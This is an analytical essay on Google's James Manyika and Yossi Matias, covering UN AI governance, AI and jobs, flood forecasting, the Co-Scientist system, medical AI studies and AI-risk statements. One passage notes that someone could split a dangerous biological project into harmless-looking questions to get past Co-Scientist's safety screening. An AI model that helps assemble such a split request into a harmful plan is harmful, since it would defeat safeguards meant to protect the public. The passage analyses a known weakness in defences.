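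He may not have changed his mind. A person can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it, and Newton did not ask about the statement. But the signatories compared the danger to nuclear war, and someone who believes that would probably bring it up more often. Manyika has spent more effort on the risk that poorer countries will miss out on AI.

From October 2023 he co-chaired a 39-member advisory body on AI for the UN secretary-general. Its final report was the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The members looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven rich countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none. They made seven recommendations, which the co-chairs explained in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*:

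- an independent scientific panel that would report every year on AI's abilities, benefits and risks
- a policy dialogue twice a year between governments, companies and civil society
- an exchange where standards bodies could compare and improve their technical standards
- a network to give more countries access to talent and expertise
- a global fund to help countries build digital infrastructure and support local AI businesses
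- a global framework for AI data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest.

The body mainly wanted to spread knowledge and resources and give more countries a say. Nothing on this list would let the UN stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Its members also warned of "missed uses", meaning benefits that people lose because they don't trust AI or lack the skills, infrastructure or good government to use it. Manyika told Newton that many members, especially those from the Global South, had insisted on adding this to the risks of misapplication and misuse. When people tell him AI is not good enough, he asks what they are comparing it with. A medical system worse than the specialists at Stanford may still help patients who have no specialist.

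This argument is good where the alternative is nothing, but weaker where a government could train more doctors and instead buys software because it is cheaper. The idea also suits a company that sells AI, although Manyika says it did not come from Google.

When asked in 2026 whether the world had made progress since then, Manyika said, "We haven't made much progress." He said most countries had agreed on the basic principles, but putting them into practice was taking much longer. His assessment was slightly harsh, because the UN General Assembly had decided in August 2025 to set up the scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, though neither can make rules that bind governments or companies.

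### Which jobs AI can automate

Manyika's argument about employment depends on the difference between tasks and occupations. He told Newton that AI can automate many more tasks than it could in 2017, and can now work on some of them for four hours or more, up from about a minute. But he said that AI could automate at least 90 per cent of an occupation's tasks in fewer than 10 per cent of the 850 to 1,000 occupations that US statisticians track.

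An invented economy with five occupations shows how both statements can be true.

| Occupation | Tasks | Tasks AI can do | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerk | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Translator | 10 | 8 | No |
| Programmer | 10 | 8 | No |
| Accountant | 10 | 7 | No |
| Nurse | 10 | 3 | No |
| All five | 50 | 35 (70%) | 1 of 5 |

AI can do 70 per cent of the tasks here, but only one of the five occupations reaches the 90 per cent threshold for counting as automatable. At a threshold of 80 per cent, three would count. If AI could do one more of the translator's tasks and one more of the programmer's, both occupations would reach 90 per cent. The number of automatable occupations can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly.

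Manyika's old institute has used a looser test. In November 2025 it estimated that current technology could in theory automate 57 per cent of US working hours, and it put about 40 per cent of jobs in "highly automatable" categories, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). It stressed that the figures were not a forecast of job losses.

Manyika also argues that the slowest step in a job, which he calls the weak link, limits the whole job. If writing a report takes an hour of research and an hour of checking, and AI makes the research 100 times faster, the research takes 36 seconds but the checking still takes an hour. The worker now finishes a report in just over an hour instead of two, so output rises by a factor of 1.98. Even if the research took no time at all, output would only double.

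This explains why impressive tools can have modest effects, but it does not show that jobs are safe. If customers want no more reports than before, the occupation survives, but the employer in this example needs only about half as many workers. If AI later speeds up the checking by the same amount, output rises a hundredfold.

Like Dean, Manyika accepts that much of this depends on demand, and he said that demand for software developers was rising. He expects some jobs across the economy to decline, others to grow and many more to change, as the work of bank tellers has since 1970.

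### Rival forecasts and the evidence so far

Newton asked Manyika about the much darker forecasts of Amodei and Suleyman. Manyika answered that two years earlier, some people had predicted that half of all jobs would disappear within two years. "Well, two years is up," he said, and he offered to bet against anyone who made the same prediction again.

Neither man's best-known forecast fits that description. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. His forecast about jobs covers only part of the workforce, and the five years end in 2030. Suleyman told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. By Manyika's own reasoning, that could happen without most of those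 jobs disappearing. Manyika would probably win the bet he offered, but it would not settle his disagreement with either man.

Manyika told Newton that "not much has happened yet", referring to both the benefits and the harms. In January 2024, he had cited estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $25 trillion to the world economy. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which he published that month with Dean and four colleagues, is about whether AI would bring growth that benefits society. By his own account, the productivity gains had still not appeared in the economy as a whole more than two years later.

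The best-known evidence that AI has harmed workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They found from payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Manyika objected that the sharp declines began around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released and well before most companies used such tools. He thought monetary policy and the after-effects of the pandemic explained most of the declines.

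He is right that ChatGPT cannot have started a decline that began before its release. But the gap kept widening into 2025, when many companies had begun to use AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm equally, such as higher borrowing costs. High interest rates could still have led firms to cut junior programmers first, so AI's share of the decline remains uncertain, though it may well be larger than the "tiny sliver" Manyika allowed.

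Since he spoke, AI has also become much better at finishing whole pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

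An agent has to get every necessary part of a project right, so weak links should keep the score low. They did in 2025, but the score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, which suggests that AI can overcome many of them quickly. Manyika can fairly answer that the model still failed at most projects, and that freelancers also have to find clients and work out what those clients want. He has less reason to assume that the share of automatable occupations will stay under 10 per cent for a decade.

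His advice on policy would still be sound even if he is wrong about the pace. He told Newton that his worry about AI and work over the next decade is how people will move from one job to another. He said that competition from China eliminated about 4 million American jobs, a small share of the total but "everything" to the people who lost them, and that the country did far too little for those people. He wants more training, wage insurance and help for people who have to change occupation. If Amodei is closer to the truth, many more workers will need that help, and they will need it sooner.

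## Yossi Matias: head of Google Research from 2024

Matias had worked at Google for eighteen years when he took charge of Google Research under Manyika. He began as an academic, studying very large data sets at Bell Labs and Tel Aviv University. He won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, for work on streaming algorithms, which estimate the properties of a flow of data too large to store. Wullman reports in *Every young person should grasp the concept of artificial intelligence* that when Google approached Matias about opening its Israeli centre, he asked what he was supposed to do there, and a senior vice president told him to work that out himself. By 2023 he oversaw about 2,000 of the centre's 2,300 employees and also managed Google's centres in India and Africa.

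For more than a decade he helped lead Search, where his teams built Autocomplete and Google Trends. His work on disasters began in December 2010, when he was in Google's Haifa office and saw smoke from a forest fire on Mount Carmel. He searched for information and found none. His team then built SOS Alerts, which add news and emergency numbers to search results during a crisis. In health, his researchers developed Med-PaLM, a language model that passed a test similar to the US medical licensing exam.

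Health and disasters remain a large part of the job, alongside education, tools for scientists and the organisation's work on computing.

### Flood forecasting and the "magic cycle"

Matias calls his approach to research the "magic cycle". MIT CSAIL's *Dertouzos Distinguished Lecture* describes it as a cycle in which a practical problem prompts basic research, the research produces a solution, and the solution raises new scientific questions. Much good applied research works this way, so the phrase is more a description than a method. His favourite example is flood forecasting.

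When Matias's team wanted to add flood warnings to SOS Alerts, nobody had forecasts they could use. He recalled in Tech Brew's *This Google exec says we’re in a ‘golden age’ of tech research* that experts had told him the problem had too many variables. Google started in 2018 with a pilot in India that relied on real-time river data, according to Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*. That approach is hard to extend because hydrologists normally adjust a model to each river using long records from its gauges, and many of the countries that suffer most from floods have few gauges.

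Google responded by training one model on rivers all over the world. This hydrologic model uses the weather and the condition of the land to forecast how much water will flow down a river. An inundation model then uses that forecast to predict which areas will flood. Because the hydrologic model has learned from thousands of rivers how rain turns into flow, Google can also apply it to a river that has no gauge.

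Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, including Matias, tested this in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024) by comparing the model with the Global Flood Awareness System, a leading European forecasting system. To imitate rivers without gauges, they kept some gauges' records out of the training data and used them only to check the forecasts. The model's forecasts of extreme events five days ahead were at least about as reliable as the European system's estimates for the same day. They also found that the model predicted floods of a size expected once in five years at least as accurately as the European system predicted those expected once a year.

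The result is fairly convincing, partly because several authors work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which helps run the rival system. But they tested forecasts of river flow, not whether warnings reach villages or whether people there can leave.

Google's forecasts covered 80 countries when the study appeared and 100 countries with 700 million people by December 2024. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) reports coverage of more than 2 billion people in around 150 countries, with forecasts up to seven days ahead. The published comparison supports equal reliability only up to five days. People living in a covered area have not necessarily received a warning.

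The charity GiveDirectly has used the forecasts to send cash to people in Kogi, Nigeria, before the water rose. Hunt reports that recipients' incomes more than doubled and that food insecurity fell by 90 per cent. She mentions no comparison group, and the cash would have helped people even without a forecast.

In the next round of the "cycle", Google worked on flash floods, which the river model had left unsolved. Flash floods often strike cities far from any gauge, so there was almost no historical data to learn from. Google used Gemini to extract records of 2.6 million past floods from more than 5 million news reports. It then trained a second model to predict whether a flash flood is likely in a given area within 24 hours, and released the forecasts in March 2026.

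Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, measured the model's recall (the share of real floods it warned of) and precision (the share of its warnings that a flood followed). They estimated that US National Weather Service warnings had a recall of 22 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. Their model did about as well in many of the countries that flood most often. This is useful where people had no warnings, but a model with recall that low misses most floods.

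The method also depends on journalists. Floods that nobody reported can't be used for training, and correct predictions of them count as false alarms. Zlydenko and Cohen acknowledge that this lowers their precision figures and that they cannot properly measure accuracy in much of Africa.

Matias has talked about his researchers' success in predicting floods. He told Tech Brew that their work on earthquake prediction has made less progress.

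### Co-Scientist

Matias increasingly wants to use AI to speed up research itself. Co-Scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, proposes hypotheses. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents, all running on Gemini with different instructions, work on it:

1. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
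2. A reflection agent criticises them, looking for errors, earlier work and weak assumptions.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate, and picks a winner.
4. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the best ones, and the new versions enter the same contest.
5. A meta-review agent collects criticisms that keep coming up and passes them to the other agents for the next round.

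The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected chance that a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a lead of 200 points means a 76 per cent chance of winning. Beating a higher-rated hypothesis earns more points than beating a lower-rated one.

Gemini produces the ratings, so a high one does not show that a hypothesis is true. To test whether higher ratings go with correct answers, Gottweis and colleagues gave the system hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Its top-rated answer was correct 78.4 per cent of the time. In a small test, specialists also judged its output on 11 open research goals and gave it decent average marks of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for likely impact.

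Laboratory work is better evidence. Co-Scientist's suggestions for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia included KIRA6, which inhibited leukaemia cells at low concentrations. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish but fail in patients, so this result is a lead for further research.

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerned antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can spread useful genes. They had worked out, but not yet published, how one family of these pieces gets into many different species. It takes tails from different viruses that infect bacteria, and each kind of tail lets it enter different hosts. They gave Co-Scientist the question, and within two days it produced a top hypothesis that matched their answer.

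New Scientist then pointed out that the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA steal viral tails, and that Co-Scientist had access to it. Penadés replied that the system had put together the parts of the answer, which were already in print but scattered. A large part of the answer was in one paper, so the system didn't discover the mechanism from nothing, but connecting published findings is a real part of research. The experiments that showed the answer was right came from the group's own years of work.

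The same ability could help someone plan a biological attack. Co-Scientist therefore screens the research goal and later the hypotheses, and logs its agents' actions. Gottweis and colleagues tested it with 1,200 dangerous goals on 40 topics and reported that it passed every check. They reasonably withheld the list because it was sensitive, but outsiders can't repeat the test without it. A determined person could also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, which are harder to catch than an openly dangerous request.

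### Empirical Research Assistance

Google's other main tool for scientists writes programs, and it works only where a computer can score the result. A researcher supplies the data, a description of the problem and a measure of success. A language model writes a program, and the system runs and scores it. The model then rewrites the program, sometimes using an idea from a published paper. Each version becomes a branch of a tree. The search usually extends the branches with the best scores, but it also tries some others in case they lead to better programs.

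Aygün and colleagues (2026) reported the results in a Nature paper that Google Research lists among Matias's publications. In one test, the system found 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. In another, it produced 14 models that forecast Covid-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

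These are strong results on problems that specialists had already worked on. The main danger is that a search through thousands of programs will find some that score well by luck, so researchers need to check the best ones on data not used in the search. Researchers also have to choose the measure of success themselves. If a hospital needs early warning of a sudden rise in admissions, the model with the lowest average error may be the wrong one.

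### Medical AI in practice

In *Head of Google Research*, a 2026 CTech interview, Matias described a study with England's National Health Service that used AI as a second reader of mammograms. He said it showed that AI helps find 25 per cent of the breast cancers that human experts miss.

This is a share of the missed cancers, not of all cancers. If 100 women have cancer and doctors find 80 of them, finding a quarter of the other 20 would raise the total to 85. That would be a great benefit to those five women. But Matias gave no figure for false alarms, and someone reading scans who calls back more healthy women will usually find more cancers too.

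An earlier study, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020), did report both. It tested Google's system on past mammograms. On the British scans, the system reduced missed cancers by 2.7 percentage points and false alarms by 1.2 points compared with the first human reader. This supports the claim that AI can help, but a test on past scans cannot show how doctors will respond to the system's advice or whether patients will live longer.

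The second claim concerns diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness if untreated. Matias described visiting Bangkok and seeing patients get a diagnosis from a machine in two minutes. The first clinics had more trouble, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020), an observational study of nurses using Google's system at 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Slow internet connections caused delays, and some patients faced a trip to a distant hospital because their photograph was rejected.

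Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later reported more encouraging results from a study of more than 7,600 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught 91.4 per cent of cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8 per cent for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Matias's claim about accuracy is therefore well supported. The study didn't measure how many people kept their sight, which also depends on whether they can get treatment.

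Matias's publications now reflect this lesson. In a 2026 paper on trust in clinical AI, he and his co-authors wrote that the hardest lessons often concern "the humans and systems around the AI". In another, 98 patients talked to the medical chatbot AMIE before seeing a doctor, while physicians watched and could step in. Google Research reported that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. But with only 98 patients, the true rate of such events could still be about 3 per cent, far too high for a service with millions of users.

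### More researchers, and stricter checks

Matias expects science to need more people, even if AI can read the literature, propose ideas and write the software. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google Research Head Yossi Matias*, that science would need fewer researchers only if people had already answered almost every question. His example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said that more people now work on proteins, and that they use its predictions to study bigger questions.

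Kantrowitz noted that Matias has an incentive to say this. The argument also has a gap. The world has never run out of unanswered questions, so the number of researchers depends on how many people someone will pay. Like Manyika's argument about jobs, it relies on demand growing as the work gets cheaper. AlphaFold also automated just one step of the work and left the rest to scientists.

In 2026 Google researchers described the Planetary Prediction Engine, which takes a question in plain language, finds and combines the data, and builds and selects a model. Google Research reports that it explained 66.1 per cent of the variation in measures of food security in Nigeria, against 31.5 per cent for the comparison method. During that year's Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it identified 15 of 18 newly affected health zones over five weekly forecasts. The best public model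 would have identified about 13.

A person still has to ask the question and decide what to do with the answer, but one person can now do what used to take a team. This fits Matias's prediction that the researcher will become "something like a facilitator" with a virtual laboratory, but it does not show that there will be more facilitators than there were researchers. Dean's Discovery Loop would reduce even the facilitator's role.

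Matias told CTech that the role of humans is "greater than ever" because people will take on problems that AI cannot solve alone. The range of such problems is changing quickly, so it is a weak basis for a long-term forecast. Scientists learn to judge results partly by doing the routine work that AI tools take over. Matias says education remains important but does not explain how students would learn this judgment without that work.

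Matias makes a stronger case for verification. He argues that testing hypotheses matters more when AI can generate endless numbers of them, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas with an experiment that detects 80 per cent of true ones and wrongly passes 5 per cent of false ones. If 200 are true, 160 pass along with 40 false ones, so four out of five positive results are right. If only 20 are true, 16 pass along with 49 false ones, so about three out of four positive results are wrong. A tool that adds many weak ideas can therefore make the published record worse unless the tests become stricter.

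Matias's researchers are also trying to make AI's claims easier to check. In a 2026 paper they argued that language models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and have improved less at recognising the limits of their knowledge. They want models to express doubt in proportion to their actual uncertainty, so that users know which answers to check first. That would save time, but a model can be confident and wrong, so users would still need experiments to test its answers.

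### Statements on AI risk

Matias, like Manyika, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. In a September 2023 interview, Wullman asked him why he had signed a letter warning about AI. Matias said he was not afraid, but thought AI was too important to leave without proper oversight. He mentioned unforeseen results and people with malicious intent. He did not believe existential dangers were "right around the corner", but said the speed of progress made it necessary to think about them now.

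It is unclear which letter they were discussing. Wullman described a warning about losing control of civilisation, signed by more than 1,120 people. That sounds like the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Signing it would have put Matias at odds with his employer, which was then developing Gemini. Wullman may have confused the two texts, since Matias did not call for a pause and his answers fit the statement on extinction risk at least as well.

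He wanted a global debate that included industry, academia and the public. He did not say who should provide oversight or what they should be able to forbid.
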